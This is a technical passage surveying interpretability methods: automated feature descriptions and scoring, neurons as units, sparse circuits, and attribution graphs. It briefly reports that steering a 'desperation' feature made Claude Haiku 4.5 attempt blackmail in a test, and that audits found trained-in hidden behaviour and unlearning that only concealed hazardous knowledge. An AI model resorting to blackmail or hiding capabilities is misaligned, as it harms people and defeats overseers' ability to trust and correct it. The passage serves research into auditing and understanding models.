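In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran the first step on 10 million tokens. In a wide SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired on this sample, so rare features need more text. They gave the describing model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. Passages this short can't reveal a feature that depends on a longer context.

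The tokens a feature promotes are a quick check on its description. For example, Neuronpedia describes a feature in layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B as "content that provides detailed analysis or explanations", and the feature's most promoted tokens include "description", "analysis" and "detail". The list also contains fragments such as "addock", and it covers only the feature's direct effect on the output.

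### What each score measures

In a detection test, a language model reads a feature's description and decides which passages activate the feature. For a feature that fires on references to Texas, the test might use 50 passages that activate it and 50 that don't. The inactive passages are either random or near misses about Louisiana and Georgia. The counts below are invented.

| Description | Active passages accepted | Random passages accepted | Accuracy | Near misses accepted | Accuracy |
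|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 40 | 1 | 89% | 4 | 86% |
| "Places in the southern United States" | 42 | 2 | 90% | 40 | 52% |

The first accuracy for "Texas" is (40 + 49)/100. With random passages, the overly broad description scores slightly higher than "Texas" because few random passages mention the southern United States. With near misses, the broad description does little better than guessing.

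Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages also makes both descriptions look better than they are, just as AUROC does for a probe that detects rare events. If one passage in 10,000 activates the feature, only 0.4% of the passages judged to match the "Texas" description would activate it.

Fuzzing, a variant of detection, tests whether a description identifies the right tokens, which detection doesn't. It involves marking tokens in each passage and checking whether the marks fit the description. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a feature described as verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, since such verbs appear in almost any passage.

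In simulation, the method OpenAI used, a language model predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Simulation is stricter than fuzzing. A description of web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the model had to work out which parts of an address activate the feature. Simulating 100 passages takes between 105,000 and 497,000 input tokens, depending on the version, while detection takes 17,000. Researchers therefore tend to simulate few passages, most of them strongly activating, so the scores provide little evidence about whether the description rules out inactive text.

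Another test has a language model write passages that should activate the feature according to its description, along with similar ones that shouldn't. This directly checks the description's boundaries, but only on the kinds of text the model writes. If the "Texas" feature also fired on Hebrew, passages about Texas and Louisiana would not reveal it.

None of these tests shows what the feature does to the output. To score that, Paulo and colleagues strengthen the feature while the model generates text, and measure how much easier the description $z$ becomes to guess from the result:

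$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big].$$

Suppose a scoring model gives the description a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.005 after the normal text. That pair contributes log 4, or 1.39, to the score. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe, so comparisons are fair only between interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. A description can also score well without explaining when the feature fires on ordinary text.

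### Unstable scores

Scores for individual features can change a lot when the sample of passages changes. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. Across new random draws of example passages, this share was 0.18 for detection on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. For simulation, it was about zero on both models. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

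Average scores over many features were much steadier, so this problem is easy to miss. It matters most to someone who picks a few well-described features to study or steer.

Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed, although fuzzing had agreed best with human ratings in the tests by Paulo and colleagues. Van der Ben and colleagues used small text samples of 320,000 tokens each, and larger ones might give steadier results. Repeating the scoring with several random draws is sensible either way.

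### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

The examples that activate a feature most strongly often look more consistent than the rest. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top examples all concerned buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, but it also fired on "buff" and "Buffy". A description based on the top examples scored 0.74 on detection, and one based on the whole range of examples scored 0.93.

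Sampling from the whole range can also produce a worse description. For a feature that responded to food, the mixed examples led to a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, while the top examples led to a description of food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Since neither method always works, it makes sense to generate a description from each and compare them on new passages from the whole range.

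In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked automatic descriptions of 50 features in a Gemma 2 2B SAE by hand and judged 19 of them faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described a feature's inputs when its outputs explained it better. Two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read, including one that used 89 words when 14 would have been enough.

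A more careful description doesn't necessarily score better. On 27 of these features, descriptions by human experts averaged 67.6% over three scores, while the automatic ones averaged 83.8%. For one feature, the automatic description "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that such qualifications confuse the scoring model. The sample is small and a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did all the scoring, but the result is a reason not to choose descriptions by score alone.

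### Agents that run their own experiments

Newer systems let an AI agent form a hypothesis about a feature, write texts to test it, steer the model and revise the description. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent averaged 81.6% on the same 27 features, slightly below the simpler automatic method. The agent could steer the model but rarely did, because steering didn't improve the scores the agent was trying to raise. In one run, it reworded a description 45 times for a gain of about 2%.

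*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that writes separate descriptions of what activates a feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are connected. It tests each description and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds. To find activating tokens without scanning a large body of text, DAFI can insert every token in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The {token}". For a single feature, this takes 87% less processing than a full scan, and the final descriptions of inputs scored almost as well (88.5% against 91.4%).

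On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% on inputs, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent called SAGE. On outputs it scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a method that doesn't revise its descriptions. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 94.0% on inputs and 54.8% on outputs on 25 features, but used about 17 times as many tokens per feature as DAFI. DAFI chooses its final descriptions using the same scores reported here, which probably inflates its results.

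### When a feature fires and what it does

A description of when a unit fires is not a description of what it does, although people often read it as one. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences.

Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of description for 215 features on which both had passed their tests, and judged that they differed in meaning for 70.7%. One feature fires on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu" and "Kauai". Another fires on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", which have no apparent connection to it. The percentage depends on how strictly one defines a difference. They counted construction materials and "mortar" as the same concept, but tourism and "Malibu" as different ones. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability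 with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that combining evidence from inputs and outputs worked best, both in tests of what activates a feature and in tests of what it causes.

Both kinds of evidence together can still miss a feature's role. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, Anthropic, May 2026) describes two transcoder features that were active when a model was asked for the colour of grass. Both seemed to mean "green", since they had similar top examples and promoted similar tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

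The two features influenced different later features. The researchers ranked these later features with a measure called TWERA, which combines the strength of the connection between two features with how often they are active together on ordinary text. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second feature was connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, which suggested that it would matter when the model had to give such a code. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

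Goel and colleagues then assembled 10 groups of 3 to 5 look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that feature. A score of 0 means Claude always put the right feature first, and a random ordering would score 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
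|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With five candidates, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 would move the right feature from an average position of 2.8 to 2.4. Guessing would give an average of 3. Opus ranked each group several times in different orders, but there were only ten separate problems, and Goel and colleagues call the work preliminary. The downstream connections seem to help, but they don't replace an intervention on the prompt in question.

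The same approach helped with features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one candidate had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model attempt blackmail in a test like the one described earlier, and strengthening the others did not.

### Delphi and Neuronpedia

Delphi is the open-source library that Paulo and colleagues released with their paper. It works on sparse autoencoders and transcoders that someone has already trained. The following command, adapted from EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, describes and scores 100 features from one layer of Pythia-160M:

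```
python -m delphi EleutherAI/pythia-160m \
  EleutherAI/Pythia-160m-SST-k32-32k \
  --name first-run --scorers detection \
  --hookpoints layers.5.mlp --max_latents 100 \
  --n_tokens 10_000_000 --filter_bos
```

Delphi saves the activations, writes the descriptions with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, and reports the detection results with histograms. Users can choose a different describing model, run it locally or through an API, and add fuzzing, simulation and other scores. Setting `non_activating_source="FAISS"` in the configuration makes Delphi search for near misses and show them to the describing model too. Delphi doesn't analyze promoted tokens, so users have to check those separately. Interpreto, the attribution library covered earlier, can learn features and label them with a language model, as Poché and colleagues explain.

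Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features without a graphics card of their own. They can search by the meaning of a feature's description or enter a text to see which features respond most. Each feature's page shows its description, its strongest examples, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and how often it fires. Users can also try the feature on their own text, to quickly test near misses such as "Texas toast", and request a new description from a model of their choice. The site also offers steering and attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists 8.6 million MLP neurons from 10 models.

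All of this data is available through an API, and some collections can be downloaded in bulk. The platform has been open source since March 2025, so researchers can also host a private copy with their own features. Lin (2025) reported in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the public data then exceeded 4 TB and included over 50 million descriptions.

The quality of these descriptions varies, and a code beside each one shows how it was made. According to Liu and colleagues, `oai_token-act-pair` means the describing model was given only activating examples, while `np_acts-logits-general` means it was also given the promoted tokens. The description of the Llama feature quoted above has the first code and was written by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

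## Using the model's own neurons as the units of analysis

Neurons are already part of the model, so researchers can study them without first training a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, which would only approximate the model. The main objection to using neurons is that many respond to several unrelated concepts, but since late 2025 a series of studies has argued that this problem is smaller than most researchers believed.

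### What a gated neuron adds

A gated neuron, described in the first section, multiplies a gate value by a second value, which can be negative. It then scales a fixed output vector by this product, its activation, and adds the result to the residual stream. If the gate's input is 3, the gate value is Swish(3) = 2.86. The neuron then adds 5.7 times its output vector if the second value is 2, and −5.7 times if it is −2. If the gate's input is −1, the gate value is only −0.27, so the amount added is about a tenth as large. Researchers call the positive and negative activations the neuron's two poles and describe them separately.

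A neuron's output vector never changes, so a neuron that fires on unrelated texts can still have a single effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It adds "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated roles if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by its effect. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

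### Sparse circuits made of neurons

The research lab Transluce revived the case for neurons in November 2025. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons had disadvantaged neurons by using the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

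The test used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers scored every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. They then measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs:

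$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit's neurons working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If $m$ is 4.0, 3.8 and 0.2 for these three (invented numbers), faithfulness is 3.6/3.8, or 0.95. A second test ablates only the circuit's neurons, which should remove the preference for the right verb form.

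With Integrated Gradients as the scoring method, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. This difference disappeared with RelP, a relative of the relevance propagation methods described earlier. RelP treats attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each gate as constants while it computes gradients, and takes one backward pass instead of the ten used for Integrated Gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect scores on both measures. The simplified gradients affected only the choice of neurons, since the final tests ran on the original model. The attention heads kept running normally, so these circuits cover only the MLPs' part of the computation.

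Arora and colleagues also traced a version of the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

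The hand-picked groups do not match their names exactly. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, a "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'", and steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. The account does not cover the remaining 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

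### Cammarata's re-reading of the classic examples

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the evidence that first turned them away from neurons. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

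The best-known example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car detector in one layer appeared to spread into several dog neurons in the next. They interpreted this as superposition, with the car stored across unrelated neurons. If so, later neurons should recover the car from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that none of them do, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

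Retraining provides stronger evidence. When InceptionV1 was retrained with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. If neurons mixed features because there were too few neurons, smaller networks should mix more. But Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones had coarser neurons, for example, one neuron for all cars rather than several for particular kinds. This counts against superposition in that image model, though language models have to be examined separately.

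For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles do a single main job, often with minor related ones that the essay calls offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two sets of results come from different models, tools and criteria, so the difference between them doesn't show how much neurons themselves have changed.

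Offshoots are central to the argument. In one example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. But a determined interpreter can find a link between almost any two concepts. One check is to look at saved copies of the model from different stages of training, where a real offshoot should appear after the concept it grew from. Another would be to mix passages from two randomly chosen neurons and count how often the same judge finds "one job" in the mixture.

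### Goodfire's tests on Qwen3.6

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the experts that the router chooses in a layer contain 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

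If the normal loss were 2.0, a rise of 2.9% would bring it to 2.058. If that rise were spread evenly across tokens, the probability of each correct token would fall by about 6%. But the same average could also result from a few large failures. If one token in a hundred accounted for the whole rise, the probability of each such token would fall to about 1/330 of its normal value, and "Austin" could be one of them.

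To find out what neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output. They grouped the results into "modes" (distinct computational roles). Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and the exceptions they found include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

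AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model given a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But even an overly broad description can do well against random text, as the previous section showed. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, but it doesn't rule out other triggers.

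The most demanding test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron. Suppose, for example, that ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that increase can be reversed. A score of 73% then means reversing 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage.

All these results depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies that explanations matter most when a model does something unexpected. It proposes tests on jailbreaks, nonsense text, strange tokens that provoke odd behaviour, and patterns the model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests testing whether a description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

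### Detection, steering and auditing with neurons

On 23 November 2026, Jasmine Shone, who did the work as an Anthropic fellow, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic published two posts on neurons in open models. In the first, they interpreted neurons' output vectors with the J-lens and tested the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons from different layers directly.

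Facts were spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. However, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. For the Dallas question, these would be neurons for Texas, capitals and Austin.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested practical uses of neurons. They chose the neurons by their most activating passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings, without labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. SAE features also did less well in the comparisons with probes. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

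An auditor also used neurons to find hidden behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Each neuron in a finetuned model has a counterpart in the original, so Shone and Dunlap could compare the two to see which neurons the training had altered. Features from an SAE trained from scratch on the finetuned model would not automatically have such counterparts. They made the same comparison on models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

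### How many neurons one prediction needs

Goodfire measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models, finding how many neurons each has to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other dense (non-mixture-of-experts) model families showed smaller rises.

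| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for verb agreement, because that circuit had to preserve only the difference between two verb forms. The 286,000 neurons have to preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text, where a single token may depend on grammar, topic, style and facts at once. The larger figures are also upper limits. Choosing neurons by activation alone probably keeps more than necessary, because a neuron with a modest activation and a long output vector can matter more than one with a large activation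 and a short vector.

The study shows that even if individual neurons are readable, there is still an enormous amount to read, and the amount grows with the size of the model. It doesn't refute the claim that they are readable.

It also qualifies Goodfire's 7.8%, which excludes the neurons in the model's shared expert. This expert processes every token, and Goodfire left all of its neurons switched on. If they are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same loss.

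Selectivity is also hard to judge because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them. If a router sent mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons would seem to specialize in law even if they would respond to many other things. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from how the tokens are grouped. inneratom-ai didn't run this check on Qwen3.6.

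### What counts as one job

The estimates of how many neurons have one role answer different questions.

| Source | Unit of counting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Neuron poles whose activating texts share a main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons with one mode, or one that dominates their causal effect | A majority |
| Shone and Dunlap | Cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

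The "John" neuron easily passes the third test but could fail the first, depending on whether a judge considers the Gospel and the password cracker related. The third test is the easiest to pass because a neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, without ever adding both at once.

The choice of activation threshold matters as much as the choice of definition. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is also where descriptions of them are most precise. The other 94% of activations are weaker and more mixed. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines. Lowering the threshold changes the description of this neuron from one narrow function to a broad function or several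 functions.

A percentile and a fraction of the maximum can give very different cut-offs. Suppose two neurons each have a maximum activation of 10, but the 97th percentile is 0.4 for one, which rarely fires, and 6 for the other, which fires often. A percentile rule would include very weak activations of the first neuron and exclude fairly strong ones of the second. A cut-off at half the maximum would be 5 for both neurons and avoid both problems. Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as a precise score, and considers the reason things share a neuron more important than the percentage. For a particular study, reporting the result at several thresholds and ablating the weak activations separately, to test whether they affect the behaviour in question, is more useful.

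### Superposition in the residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that are using nearly all their capacity. The residual stream needs compression much more. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and all of them write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of the output vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so the rest have to overlap. Linsefors argues that compressing concepts in the neurons as well would produce too much interference, and that the machinery to correct the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

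In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic take a different view of neurons, describing them as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context. But they agree that the narrow residual stream forces overlap, and they point out that the weights can therefore show connections the model doesn't use, whatever units a researcher chooses. For example, if the output vector of one neuron and the input vector of a later one have a dot product of 0.5, the two appear to be connected, even if they never fire on the same text and the connection is a by-product of the overlap. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens.

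Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, researchers therefore could not understand a model from its weights alone. They would still have to run it on real prompts to find out which connections carry a signal.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition offers a third choice of unit. Instead of splitting activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, it splits the weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces:

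$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$, to its output. Training optimizes the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and most of them can be removed on any given input with little effect on the model's output.

Neurons are a special case. In the matrix that turns neuron activations into the MLP's output, each neuron corresponds to one piece, which reads that neuron's activation and writes its output vector. A decomposition can also combine neurons. If two neurons both have the output vector (3, 4), then

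$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so one piece, which reads the sum of their activations, does the work of both. In the other direction, a neuron with two unrelated roles could contribute to two separate pieces, each needed on different texts. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method requires training, and the pieces it finds depend on the training objective. Unlike one, it describes the model's own weights, so the explanation concerns the mechanism that produces the activations as well as the activations themselves.

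Linsefors cites a result from VPD, Goodfire's version of the method, as a further reason to doubt superposition in neurons. VPD split the MLPs into fewer active pieces than there are neurons. If each neuron performed several unrelated functions, there should have been more pieces than neurons. The count is reliable only if the decomposition is accurate, though, and a method biased towards using few pieces at a time might merge rare functions or miss them.

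## Tracing a computation from prompt to output

A neuron or feature that represents Texas only partly explains why the model answers "Austin". Researchers also need to know what activates it and what later components do with it. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a task. Some methods search for the connections a task depends on across many prompts, while attribution graphs trace learned features on a single prompt.

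### Searching for the connections behind a task

Every attention head and MLP reads what all earlier components have added to the residual stream, so each component has a connection to every component after it. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections if the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately. A search for a circuit has four steps:

1. Choose a task, a measure such as the logit difference, and a set of prompts with altered versions.
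2. Score each connection by how much the measure changes when the connection carries its value from the altered prompt.
3. Keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit.
4. Give all other connections their values from the altered prompts, and test whether the model still does the task.

The best-known circuit performs the name task described earlier, in which a sentence mentions Mary once and John twice and GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced the circuit, largely by hand, to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, later ones turn attention away from "John", and the name mover heads copy the remaining name. *Sparse Feature Circuits* credits the study with proposing path patching. According to Chen and colleagues, the study was among the first to show that a small part of a language model can support a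 task, and that ablating most of the rest has little effect.

ACDC, a 2023 method, automates the search. It removes one connection at a time, measures the effect on the task and restores the connection if the effect exceeds a threshold. This takes at least one run per connection, or 32,491 runs for GPT-2 small. Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.6 million connections, counted the same way, so the search would take about 44 hours at a tenth of a second per run.

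Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate from attribution patching to connections. The score of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$s_{u \to v} = (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \nabla_{x_v} M,$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and altered prompts, $x_v$ is the input to $v$, and $M$ is the measure. Scoring every connection takes no more passes through the model than scoring components does. The estimates have the same errors, which a common variant, EAP-IG, reduces by averaging gradients over several points, as Integrated Gradients does.

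A third approach, mask optimisation, gives every connection an adjustable switch and trains all the switches together to preserve the model's performance on the task with as few connections as possible. Unlike EAP, it can account for connections that matter only in combination, but it needs a training run for each task.

Unlike these methods, which all need a dataset of prompts, the LM Transparency Tool needs only one sentence. It starts at the prediction and works back through the layers, keeping the attention connections and MLPs that contributed most to each vector. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying method as 100 times faster than typical searches based on patching. A user can click on a connection to see which head was responsible, or on an MLP to see which neurons contributed most and which tokens they promote. In one example,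 a small model completes the end date of a war that began in 1732, and the display shows an MLP promoting numbers above 32. The tool supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and users can add other models. Its scores come from attribution, so supporting a causal claim still requires an intervention.

### Building an attribution graph

Heads and MLPs do many unrelated things, so a circuit made of them can show where a computation happens without showing what it represents. Attribution graphs use transcoder features instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them as follows:

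1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers, and substitute its features for the MLPs.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they take.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's output. On this prompt, the substitute now has exactly the same activations and logits as the original.
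4. Calculate the direct effect of every token, active feature and error term on every later feature and on the most likely output tokens.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group those that play the same role into "supernodes".
7. Test the resulting account by changing the features in the original model.

Fixing the attention weights and normalisation makes step 4 exact. With both held constant, the input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum,

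$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. One backward pass from $t$ gives every term. In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature might receive 2.0 from "Texas", 1.5 from "say a capital", 0.3 from "Dallas" and 0.6 from error terms, for a total of 4.4. If the feature's threshold is 3, the graph predicts that it would switch off without "Texas". The 0.6 is unexplained, because error terms have no inputs to trace.

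Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To prune them, the software takes the absolute values of each node's inputs, rescales them to sum to one, and adds up the influence along all paths to the output, using the same series that CAGE uses for generated text. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, light pruning left 236 nodes and the default setting left 55. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

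Without the error terms, the best transcoder for an 18-layer test model gave the same top prediction as the original model on only half of the prompts. The test used fairly hard prompts, on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

An exact match on one prompt also doesn't mean that the substitute works the way the model does. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model strengthens "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the graph doesn't show this.

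### The Dallas graph

The main path in the Dallas graph runs through "Texas" to "Austin". Just before the output, the path includes two groups of features that promote particular words. The "capital" features activate the first, "say a capital", which combines with "Texas" to activate the second, "say Austin". Direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" form the memorised route. Lindsey and colleagues also found less expected features. One "Texas" feature responds mainly to the state's law and government, and a late feature makes "Austin" less likely when it is about to be the answer, perhaps to moderate the model's confidence.

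The researchers grouped and labelled the features before testing them. Besides the "Dallas" test described earlier, they suppressed the "capital" features, which weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with words that were not capitals. Swapping "Texas" for "California" made the model answer "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step, because the new answer depended on which state the researchers inserted. Swapping in places other than US states also changed the answer but needed stronger interventions, so those features may fit less naturally into this circuit.

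Some of the agreement between such tests and the graph is automatic. The software holds the edited activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph's direct connections. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output. They usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly, with mixed results. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating the first feature in the real model. When the researchers disturbed activations in both the model and its substitute, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed more in later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby steps than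 for long chains.

Graphs can reveal steps that are hard to guess from the answer. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths, then combines them into 95. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 while keeping the approximate size. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such numbers.

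These are selected successes. The success rate of about a quarter, mentioned in the first section, is Lindsey and colleagues' estimate, not a formal measurement. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### What fixed attention leaves out

Because the method fixes the attention weights, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to the position it came from. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph's direct connection from the first "Sally" to the answer is correct, but it explains almost nothing because it doesn't show why the model attended to that token.

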